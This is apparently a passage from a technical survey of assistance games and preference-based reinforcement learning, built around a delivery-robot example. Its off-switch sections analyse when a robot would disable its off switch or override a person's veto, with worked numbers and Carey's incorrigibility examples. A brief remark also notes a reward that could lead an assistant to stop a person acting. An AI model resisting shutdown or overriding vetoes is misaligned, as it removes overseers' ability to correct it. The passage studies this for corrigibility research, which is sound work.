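This is a POMDP whose hidden part, $\theta$, never changes, so the Bellman equation over beliefs applies directly. The unknown objective plays the same role as the unknown gain in dual control. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues.

A fixed response model doesn't account for how people adapt to a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also look for the best pair of policies, one for each player. Problems of this kind are extremely hard in general, but this one is simpler because $\theta$ is the only private information. They prove that the best pair also solves a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of world state and objective, so the robot needs to know only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. Choosing actions is still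 hard, because the planner has to specify what the person would do under every possible objective. With ten objectives and four actions for the person, there are about a million such plans for a single step.

### Learning first or learning on the job

In reward learning, the usual alternative, the robot first learns about the reward from demonstrations or comparisons and then acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, since the robot learns nothing more while acting alone, the best it can do is maximise the average reward under its final belief.

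Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel for either the front door or the garden shed, both equally likely, and its owner will be home in ten minutes. The path forks after a ten-minute drive, and both destinations are one minute beyond the fork. Delivering to the right place earns 10, delivering to the wrong place earns nothing, and each minute subtracts 0.1. If the robot guesses and leaves at once, it expects 5 − 1.1 = 3.9. If it waits for the owner, asks, and then leaves, it gets 10 − 2.1 = 7.9. If it drives to the fork and asks from there, it gets 10 − 1.1 = 8.9. A robot that must finish learning before it acts cannot follow this last plan, because the plan starts with driving that is useful for either destination and leaves the question until later.

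*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches. It showed that an assistant that solves the game can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning does, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). However, the assistant faces a harder planning problem and must predict how the person will behave throughout the task.

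### What ordinary actions reveal

People reveal a lot about their objectives without answering any questions. Suppose the owner pushes a wheelbarrow round the lawn, although crossing it would save a minute, which is worth 1 point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an owner who doesn't mind wheel marks would do this 27% of the time, and one who strongly minds them would do it almost always. The robot's belief that the owner doesn't mind wheel marks therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.29, with no extra effort from anyone.

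This inference assumes that the owner acts as if the robot weren't there, but in an assistance game the owner often has a reason to act differently. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot considers all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

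If $\theta=0.49$, a person considering only the value of their own two items would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is probably well below one half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At those limits, making one of each gives the same total reward, including the robot's items, as making two of the more valuable item.

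Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid to teach it where the rewards were. The person gave either an expert demonstration, going straight to the nearest high reward and staying there, or an instructive one, visiting each area of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots trained on instructive demonstrations had significantly lower regret than those trained on expert ones. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed the person was moderately reliable. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it assumes the person acts at random, and it can't distinguish between objectives that share the same best route if it assumes the person acts perfectly.

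### Provoking a revealing response

A robot can also act so that the person's next move will be informative. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, applied this to a self-driving car that needs to know whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, summarises the method. The car chooses its controls $u$ to maximise

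$$R_{\text{car}}(u,\hat u_H(u))+\lambda\big(H(b)-\mathbb{E}[H(b')]\big),$$

where $\hat u_H(u)$ is the predicted reaction of the other driver and the second term is information gain about that driver's style. The car nudges towards the other lane, because an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would carry on. At a four-way stop, it inches into the junction for the same reason. In simulation and in a user study, this worked significantly better than passive observation.

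The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning, as in explicit dual control, since the full POMDP was too hard to solve. This is also not strictly an assistance game, because the car serves its own passenger while the other driver has to brake.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, apply the idea to a robot that shares the person's goal. They look for critical decision points, states where people with different goals would act differently next. They score a state by adding up how much the predicted next actions differ between each pair of goals. Their planner looks four moves ahead and favours paths that lead to such states, but also favours steps that are useful for many goals.

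In the main test, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. If the ingredients so far suit both a salad and a stew, the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients instead of putting anything in the bowl or the pan. This leaves the person with few steps that both dishes share, and once they put the kale in the pan, the robot can tell that the dish is a stew.

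Without mistakes, a dish took 18.7 steps on average. In simulation, the new method added 0.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for a planner that used information gain and 11.0 for one that followed the most likely recipe without steering the person. The information-gain planner often committed too early to a specific ingredient, such as an onion for a smoothie. The comparison doesn't isolate the measure of information, because the information-gain planner was also rewarded for advancing the most likely recipe, while the new one was rewarded for steps common to many recipes. The new method performed worse when Ghose and colleagues removed either part of its objective. On a real robot, they ran only two case studies, with one of the researchers as the cook. The new method took one and three extra steps, and the alternatives took seven to ten.

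### Whether to ask or act

Questions are the most direct source of information, but they take the person's time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat a conversation with a language-model assistant as an assistance game in which most of the moves are messages. Their assistant, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), decides at each turn whether to ask a question or act on the request.

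1. A language model proposes several interpretations of the request, five in the question-answering tests, and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become the belief.
2. It proposes five questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answer under every interpretation, updates the belief, and estimates how good its response would then be.
3. It estimates how good its response would be if it acted immediately.
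4. It subtracts the cost of the messages. In these tests a message is free up to a word limit that the user sets, and longer ones cost more.

Let $R^{\text{act}}(b)$ be the expected reward from responding under belief $b$, after costs. If the user can correct a bad response, then responding also brings information, so its value is

$$V^{\text{act}}(b)=R^{\text{act}}(b)+\mathbb{E}\big[R^{\text{act}}(b')-C(\text{correction})\big],$$

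where the second term is zero if the user accepts the response or cannot reply. The value of asking is

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b)=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b')\big]-C(\text{question})-C(\text{answer}),$$

and REVOIR asks only if this is higher than $V^{\text{act}}(b)$.

When a user can correct an assistant's mistakes, guessing can be better than asking a question. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and is equally likely to mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. A correct answer is worth 1. Asking which film the user means and getting a reply subtracts 0.1, as does a correction. If the first answer is final, guessing is worth 0.5 on average and asking is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong answer, guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, which is more than asking.

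The earlier comparison with information gain comes from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. The table adds other methods and the effect of corrections. It uses the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the best-scoring setting for the first two methods. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the counts are average questions per conversation, plus corrections in the last column. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model reasons in words and has no explicit rule for when to ask.

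| Method | Score, answer final | Questions | Score, user may correct | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 0.55 | 5.6 | 0.57 | 3.6 |
| Same, with information gain | 0.54 | 5.3 | 0.58 | 6.9 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 0.52 | 3.9 | 0.54 | 11.9 |
| ReAct | 0.54 | 3.8 | 0.57 | 5.1 |
| Never ask | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

The same model scored only 0.62 when it was shown the correct answer and had to put it in its own words, so there was little room for improvement. REVOIR's main advantage is that it needs less of the user's time when corrections are possible, and it was the only method that made fewer total demands on the user in that setting. With a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version and the uncertainty threshold asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR when the answer was final. ReAct asked very few questions and scored clearly lower.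 Giving the model more time to reason didn't make it ask more.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did better by listing the actors from every version of the film instead of asking a question, and the scoring did not penalise the extra length. A response that covers every interpretation can replace a question if it takes little effort to read, but a robot delivering a parcel has to choose one destination.

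The second test, ADAPT, is closer to the delivery robot's problem. The assistant prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR was given examples of users' preferences, and it satisfied 59% of preferences for users in those examples and 56% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. A policy of always asking scored about six points lower than REVOIR. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so unlike the robot at the fork, it could not learn during the task.

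The users in these conversations were all language models that had been given the intended meaning. REVOIR predicted their replies with a different model and different prompts, so its response model was somewhat wrong, as it would be with people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also simulated inattentive users by making a fifth of the replies unhelpful ones such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still had the highest score when the answer was final.

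Nine people then read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. People would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, which accounts for most of the disagreements. Real users might therefore correct the assistant less often than the simulations suggest. Nobody has yet measured how REVOIR performs in conversation with real users.

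### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ objectives

Earlier assistance games had at most about 20 possible objectives. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan for the house. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. The assistant can't ask questions, so it can learn about the plan only by watching the person build.

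Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, using an imitation of a human player as its partner. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because the blocks it placed early in training were usually wrong. Rewarding it only for its own actions, along with other changes, helped slightly, but it still built at most 7% of the house. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because it might teach an assistant to keep the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

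The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from choosing actions. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, what the person will do next, how good the current situation is, and which actions look promising. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and pick an action, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The network then learns from the search results and from what actually happened. With the same simulated partner, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 200 to 158.

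The response model also mattered. Simulated people trained only to maximise reward built about 80% of the house in three minutes, while real people built 25%. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted single actions well but built too slowly. The best response model combined imitation with planning, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the assistant for their final tests. They compared this assistant with one trained to imitate a skilled human helper.

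| Assistant | Actions by simulated person | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rated by real people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Skilled human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, the main method for language models, because people would find it hard to judge single moves in this game.

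### Learning to assist over many rounds

AssistanceZero trains with a model of the person before it works with a real one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead study a person and an assistant who must learn to work together from scratch, over $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees their own preference, which may differ from the last round's, and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both then receive the same reward. They need a shared code that maps each of the person's actions to a response from the assistant, but the person's actions also affect the reward directly.

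A code pairs each of the person's actions with one response. In each round, the person picks the pair that best suits their current preference. The number of possible codes grows exponentially, but adding a pair helps less when the code already has many good ones. Problems with such diminishing returns have efficient algorithms that reach a fraction $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction here unless RP = NP, and most experts believe that these two classes of computational problems are different.

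They therefore measure regret against 63% of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithms keep this regret to order $T^{3/4}$, or $\sqrt T$ if the person and the assistant agree in advance on how sequences of the person's actions will represent the assistant's policies. The person's algorithm rarely changes its code, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when it does.

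These guarantees require the person to follow a prescribed algorithm, which few owners of a delivery robot would do. They also require the assistant to observe the reward after every round, which the delivery robot cannot do. They allow the person's preferences to change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant's actions. If preferences do respond to those actions, there are fundamental limits on what any algorithm can achieve.

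### The off switch

A robot that knows it may be wrong about the objective has a reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this as an assistance game with a single decision. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot can take an action of unknown value $u$, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. Disabling the off switch amounts to taking the action without letting the person decide.

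If the person knows $u$ and always chooses correctly, deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]$, while the robot's best choice on its own is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[u],0)$. The difference is the value of the information in the person's decision, so it is never negative. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2. If such a person can veto the action, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the person's judgement is worth 4. Before this result, researchers had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

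People make mistakes, though. Let $p$ be the robot's belief that the action is good, and let the person decide wrongly with probability $e$. Then

$$\text{acting}=20p-10,\qquad \text{deferring}=10(p-e).$$

Deferring is better than acting exactly when $1-p>e$, that is, when the robot thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. If $p=0.99$ and the person errs 10% of the time ($e=0.1$), acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 8.9, so the robot has an incentive to disable the switch.

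*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person first sends a message about their preferences. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but with a less rational person, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

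### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey objected that this incentive depends on the robot having the right beliefs. (CIRL is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' name for assistance games, and a system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.) Carey gave examples in which a programmer's mistake in the set of possible reward functions removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command.

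This can happen with the numbers above. Suppose the robot believes that an action is good with probability 0.99, but the true probability is 0.6. It expects 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from deferring, so it acts, when acting is really worth 2 and deferring 5. It would go ahead even after a veto, because it would treat the veto as a probable mistake. If the person errs 10% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the robot's belief only from 0.99 to 0.92, and it still expects 8.3 from acting. If every reward function it considers rates the action as good, its belief is 1 and no number of vetoes will lower it.

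One reply is that the robot should allow for its designers' mistakes. If it assigns more than 23% probability to the true figure being 0.6, its overall belief in the action falls below 0.9 and it defers by its own calculation. But its designers have to foresee the kind of mistake and include it among the hypotheses. Carey preferred systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. In the example, a fixed rule to defer would lose 0.9 when the robot's confidence is justified and gain 3 when it is not.

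Another reply is to change how the robot interprets people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot can be impossible to correct even when the person never makes a mistake. For example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place, with the person moving first. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

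Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot's belief in the first shape rises to only 1/3, because it assumes that someone working alone would always make this move for the first shape and would make it half the time for the second. The robot then puts its own block on top and completes the second shape. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the second shape and completes it by putting its block at the side. Whenever the prior probability of the first shape is below 1/3, the person can do nothing to get it.

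Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person chooses actions to be understood. Someone who wanted the second shape could start with either block, but starting with the top one would make their goal clearer. If the person starts with the side block, the robot therefore infers that they want the first shape, and its belief in that shape goes to 1 from any nonzero prior. This reasoning works only if the person imagines a robot that sometimes errs. If the robot were certain to build the second shape either way, someone who wanted the first would have no reason to prefer one move to the other.

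Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in any game where each goal has its own distinct set of signalling actions and these signals do not reduce the person's reward. The calculation is then about as easy as planning with a known goal. The proof also assumes, in the limit, that the person is perfectly rational. They tested the method only in calculations for the block-building game.

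The result depends on people signalling in this way. Suppose the person acts as if alone, and the first shape really is what they want 20% of the time. The ordinary robot always builds the second shape and is right 80% of the time. The new robot is always right when the person wants the first shape but misreads them half the time when they want the second, so it is right only 60% of the time overall. If the person does signal, it is always right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have questioned such methods because of this dependence. They reply that the robot at least responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the outcome. This helps when the robot has given the true objective too low a probability, but not when the true objective is missing from its hypotheses.

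## When dynamics and objective are both unknown

On its first day, the delivery robot may not know how strongly it steers or where its owner wants the parcel. Write $\theta_T$ for what it doesn't know about the dynamics and $\theta_R$ for what it doesn't know about the objective. Its belief is then a joint distribution over both. The Bellman equation over beliefs applies unchanged, with the pair $(\theta_T,\theta_R)$ in place of $\theta$, so one equation weighs a trial run against a question. Each observation consists of the next state $s'$ and whatever the robot hears from its owner, $y$, which may be nothing. Usually the physics determines $s'$ and the owner's wishes determine $y$, so Bayes' rule splits into two factors:

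$$b'(\theta_T,\theta_R)\propto T_{\theta_T}(s'\mid s,a)\;P(y\mid a,\theta_R)\;b(\theta_T,\theta_R).$$

If the robot's beliefs about the dynamics and the objective start out independent, they stay independent, because driving changes only the first and answers change only the second. The robot still has to plan for both together, because the value of learning about one depends on how much it knows about the other.

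### An unknown gain and an unknown target

A plant with a single move is enough to show this. Let

$$x'=bu+\xi,$$

where the noise $\xi$ has variance $Q$. The controller believes that the gain $b$ has mean 1 and variance 1. It wants $x'$ to land on a target $g$, which it believes has mean 2 and variance 1, independently of $b$. The cost is $(x'-g)^2$, and the controller never observes it. For the robot, $u$ is a steering command, $x'$ is its position across the path after the move, and $g$ is the position its owner wants. The expected cost is

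$$(u-2)^2+u^2+1+Q.$$

The term $u^2$ comes from the variance of the gain, as in dual control, and the 1 is the variance of the target. A certainty-equivalent controller applies $u=2$, for a cost of $5+Q$, while the best input is $u=1$. The table shows how much the controller would benefit from learning either unknown exactly before it moves.

| Learned before the move | Best input | Expected cost | Saving |
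|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | $3+Q$ | – |
| Target $g$ | $g/2$ | $2.5+Q$ | 0.5 |
| Gain $b$ | $2/b$ | $1+Q$ | 2 |
| Both | $g/b$ | $Q$ | 3 |

Uncertainty about the gain halves the input, another example of caution. Uncertainty about the target only adds a constant to the expected loss. If the variance of $g$ were 100 instead of 1, the expected loss would be much larger, but the controller would still apply an input of 1.

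As before, a larger input gives a better measurement of $b$. But the distribution of $x'$ does not depend on $g$, so no input, however large, reveals the target. The controller has to learn it in some other way, such as by asking.

The separate savings add up to 2.5, less than the 3 from learning both. This is because learning $g$ is worth 1 if the controller already knows $b$ and only 0.5 if it doesn't. In general, if the gain has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, learning the target saves its variance multiplied by

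$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With a mean gain of 0, the controller applies no input wherever the target is, so there is no value in knowing the target. The order of learning can therefore matter. If asking the owner a question carries a penalty of 0.75, it isn't worth asking before the controller knows $b$, but it is afterwards. A planner that considers the question only at the start would never ask it.

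Planning to ask about the target can also change how much the controller probes. Suppose it makes two such moves with the same $b$ and $g$, its total cost is the sum of the two moves' costs, and the noise has variance 1. Its best first input is then about 1.15 instead of 1, because what it learns about the gain from the first move helps it choose the second. The best first input would be the same if the target were known to be exactly 2. But if the owner will reveal $g$ between the moves, it rises to about 1.19, since an accurate estimate of the gain is more useful when the controller knows the target.

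### Averaging over rewards and over dynamics

Much of this carries over to any MDP. Fix a policy $\pi$ and suppose the dynamics are known. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later visits for less according to the discount factor. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, writes the policy's value as these visits multiplied by the rewards:

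$$V^\pi_R=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

This is linear in $R$, so the average value over a belief about the reward equals the value under the average reward $\bar R$. This explains Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result that a robot that will learn nothing more about its objective should maximise the average reward. A lemma in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equivalent statement that, for given dynamics, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the lowest expected regret.

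The value of the *best* policy is only piecewise linear in the reward, as Turner also notes, so the mean reward is no longer enough to choose an action when the controller expects to learn more. Turner studies a game in which an assistant must act before a person tells it the objective. Suppose a robot finds an old crate, and throwing it away is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5 to the owner. Judged by the mean reward, throwing it away and leaving it are both worth 0. If the owner will give instructions tomorrow, leaving it is worth 2.5.

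Averaging over the dynamics can give wrong predictions even when the controller will learn nothing more. Suppose a ramp has two stretches with the same surface, and the robot believes that its wheels either grip on both or slip on both, with equal probability. A planner that uses the average dynamics gives the robot an independent 50% chance on each stretch, so it predicts a 25% chance of reaching the top, when the correct chance is 50%. If the robot instead needs one success in two attempts at a single stretch, the planner predicts 75%, but the correct chance is still 50%.

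The difference arises because rewards along a trajectory add up, while transition probabilities multiply. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages when the same unknown appears in every factor. Over a single step there is no such product, so the controller can safely average over the possible distributions of the next state. Averaging the parameter instead can give a different distribution. In the example above, the averaged distribution of $x'$ has variance $u^2+Q$, but setting $b$ to its mean gives a variance of only $Q$.

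The controller should also average the reward function over uncertain parameters of the objective, rather than use the mean of those parameters. With a squared cost, using the mean of $g$ gives the same best action as averaging the cost over $g$, but this isn't true in general. If the parcel is equally likely to belong at the front door or at the garden shed, the average destination is somewhere on the lawn, where a delivery gets no reward. Averaging the reward function gives each possible destination half the reward.

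The rule also fails when beliefs about $b$ and $g$ are correlated. If their covariance is $c$, the best input in the example becomes $1+c/2$, so uncertainty about the target now affects the action. Moving can also provide information about the target. If heavy parcels weaken the steering and usually belong in the shed, a sluggish turn suggests that the parcel should go there.

Finally, the rule assumes that the controller cares only about the average. Suppose a route returns either 10 or −1 with equal probability, depending on what the owner wants. Its average of 4.5 is better than the path's 4, but a robot that guards against the worst case takes the path.

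### Comparing trajectories in an unknown environment

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent usually has to learn the dynamics and the objective at the same time, and it gets comparisons between trajectories instead of rewards. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) proves regret bounds for this problem with known and unknown dynamics, so comparing them shows how much not knowing the dynamics adds to the bound.

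In each of $T$ rounds, the learner runs two policies for $H$ steps each, and a person chooses between the two trajectories according to the Bradley–Terry response model. A trajectory's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with unknown weights. A feature may describe the whole trajectory, such as whether the robot ever touched the lawn. Regret is the difference between the best policy's score and the average score of the two policies.

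When the dynamics are known, the learner can calculate the expected features of any policy. It fits the weights to the answers so far and discards every policy that is clearly worse than another, given the remaining uncertainty. It then runs the two remaining policies whose expected features differ most in directions where the weights are uncertain. Either could still be the best policy, so the learner gets an informative comparison without giving up much reward. Regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms and some constants, and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

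When the dynamics are unknown, the learner also estimates transition probabilities by counting. It discards policies less readily and favours pairs that would visit rarely tried actions. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bound becomes

$$\kappa d\sqrt T+H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAdTH}+HS\sqrt{AdTH},$$

again without logarithms. The constant $\kappa$ is large when the person's answers can become nearly certain. It is about 5 if scores differ by at most 1. With 50 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 5 features, the first term is then about $25\sqrt T$ and the other two add up to about $10{,}000\sqrt T$.

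These figures are upper bounds, and only their dependence on $d\sqrt T$ is close to a known lower bound, so they don't prove that the dynamics are 400 times as hard to learn. The algorithm is also impractical, because it searches over policies that can depend on the whole history, and the number of these grows faster than exponentially.

Posterior sampling is a simpler way to explore both unknowns. The agent draws one model of the dynamics and one reward function from its belief, acts as if both were true, updates the belief and draws again. Because the draws vary, the agent explores without a separate exploration bonus. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) applies this to comparisons of trajectories, starting from existing data from people of varying competence. The thesis proves bounds on simple regret, which measures only how far the final policy falls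 short of the optimal one.

### Learning the dynamics first and asking people later

In Dueling RL, the person answers a question in every round, even when the learner chose its trajectories mainly to find out how the environment works. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this waste by separating the two kinds of learning. Their algorithm, REGIME, has four steps:

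1. Learn a model of the dynamics by reward-free exploration, without involving people.
2. Use the model to choose pairs of policies whose expected features differ in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and run each pair in the real environment.
3. Ask people to compare the trajectories in every pair. They can do this in parallel, because no question depends on an earlier answer.
4. Fit the reward to the answers and plan with it.

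This is optimal experiment design in which people's judgments are the measurements. The choice of pairs does not depend on the reward, so the same trajectories can be reused for several people or tasks, as long as each reward is a weighted sum of the same features.

For a final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the requirements are of order

$$\text{labels}=\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{pairs of runs}=\frac{S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

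leaving out logarithms and the dependence on $H$. The number of labels (people's answers) depends on the complexity of the reward and not on the number of states or actions. Pacchiano and colleagues' method needs a label for every pair of runs.

How much this saves depends on $\kappa$, which grows exponentially with the largest total reward. Suppose there are again 50 states, 4 actions and 5 features, and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the largest total reward. If that reward is 1, the formulas give 65,000 labels for 5.1 million pairs of runs. If it is 5, they give 2.3 million labels for 2.5 million pairs, so most of the saving is gone. When one run is far better than another, almost everyone picks it, so it is hard to tell from the answers how much better it is.

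Zhan and colleagues therefore also analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state. The number of labels needed then depends on how much reward a single wrong action can lose, which is often far less than the total reward of a trajectory. But the analysis assumes that people judge each action by what would happen if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. The owner would need to know what the robot can do, so a mistaken belief about how it steers could look like a preference.

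REGIME can learn the dynamics without extra labels from people, but its guarantee requires an accurate dynamics model, and the required accuracy increases with the number of steps. This is easier to achieve when the agent can practise cheaply than when test runs are dangerous or expensive.

### Exploring for both at once

Practical systems usually learn both unknowns together. An early exploration method for this setting used only uncertainty about the objective. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) trained three reward models on the same answers to preference queries and gave the agent a bonus wherever the models' predictions differed. They reduced the bonus during training. They added it to PEBBLE, a preference-based method that has no model of the dynamics, and tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks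 for a robot arm. With 5,000 simulated answers, adding the bonus raised the success rate from 94% to 99% at opening a drawer and from 80% to 90% at sweeping an object into a hole.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, combine uncertainty about the reward and the dynamics in one planning score. UBP2 trains ensembles of reward models, dynamics models and value functions, which estimate the reward to be had after the plan ends. It scores a sequence of actions by

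$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\hat q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big).$$

$\hat r$ and $\hat q$ are average predictions of the reward and the later value, and each $\sigma$ measures how much predictions differ across an ensemble of models. The program tunes the three weights $\lambda$ during training. At every step, the planner samples 512 action sequences, keeps the 64 best, samples again around those, and repeats this six times. It then takes the first action and plans again.

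The terms $\sigma^d$ and $\sigma^r$ both encourage the robot to go where its models disagree. Going where the dynamics models disagree shows the robot which of them was right. The robot learns nothing about the reward from a trajectory, however, until someone compares it with another, so the reward bonus only helps it collect trajectories for future comparisons. UBP2 therefore drops all the bonuses once it has used up its budget of comparisons, and follows an ordinary learned policy from then on.

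UBP2 chooses its questions by scoring pairs of ten-step segments from all its recorded data. Each reward model gives a probability that the first segment is better, and the pair's score is the mean of these probabilities plus their standard deviation. This score differs from information gain. If every model is certain that the first segment is better, the score is 1 + 0 = 1. If half the models are certain of this and the other half are certain of the opposite, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the agent would learn only from the second question. The score is highest when about 85% of the models are certain that the first segment is better and the rest are certain of the opposite.

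Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 answers per task. A program gave all the answers, using the task's true reward. Averaged over training, so that faster learning counts for more, UBP2's success rate was 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for Liang and colleagues' method and 61.6% for another method without a dynamics model. UBP2 had the best score on nine of the ten tasks. Its success rate was still low on the hardest ones, averaging 30% at hammering a nail with 10,000 answers.

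They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The last column gives the largest gap, on any one task, between each reduced version and the best version they tried.

| Version | Average success (%) | Largest gap on one task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1 | 13.8 |
| No reward bonus | 75.5 | 15.8 |
| No value bonus | 74.3 | 34.9 |
| No dynamics bonus | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| Questions chosen without the score | 69.3 | 27.7 |
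| None of the four | 62.6 | 37.8 |

Removing either the dynamics bonus or the rule for choosing questions lowered performance by 6 to 7 points, while removing the reward bonus lowered it by 0.6. This is consistent with the example with $b$ and $g$, because the agent learned about the dynamics by acting and about the reward by asking. The evidence is limited, however, because there were only five runs per task, results on individual tasks varied widely, and the value bonus also reflects some uncertainty about the reward.

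Liang and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. Their bonus for disagreement about the reward helped PEBBLE more than a bonus for disagreement about the dynamics did. One likely reason is that PEBBLE doesn't plan with a dynamics model, so learning a better one wouldn't improve its performance.

Nabail and colleagues prove that UBP2's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The bound has matching terms for the dynamics and the reward, but the proof assumes that the reward model's error estimates are reliable rather than deriving this from people's answers. They acknowledge this assumption as a limitation. Because of it, the proof does not show how many answers the agent needs.

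When the agent learned from camera images, a method without a dynamics model did better than UBP2 at making a simulated cheetah run. When Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of the bonuses after training, so that the planner avoided uncertainty, its success rate at opening a drawer fell from 78% to 31%. They suspect that the ensembles' disagreement is a useful guide to exploration but a poor measure of risk.

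### Asking about trajectories that nobody has run

A robot can also use a learned dynamics model to generate its questions. It can show the owner a simulation of driving across the flower bed instead of actually doing it to find out whether the owner minds. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) introduces MoP-RL, a system based on this idea. MoP-RL first explores without any reward and trains a dynamics model on the results. Its planner then works much like UBP2's, improving a set of candidate action sequences over several rounds.

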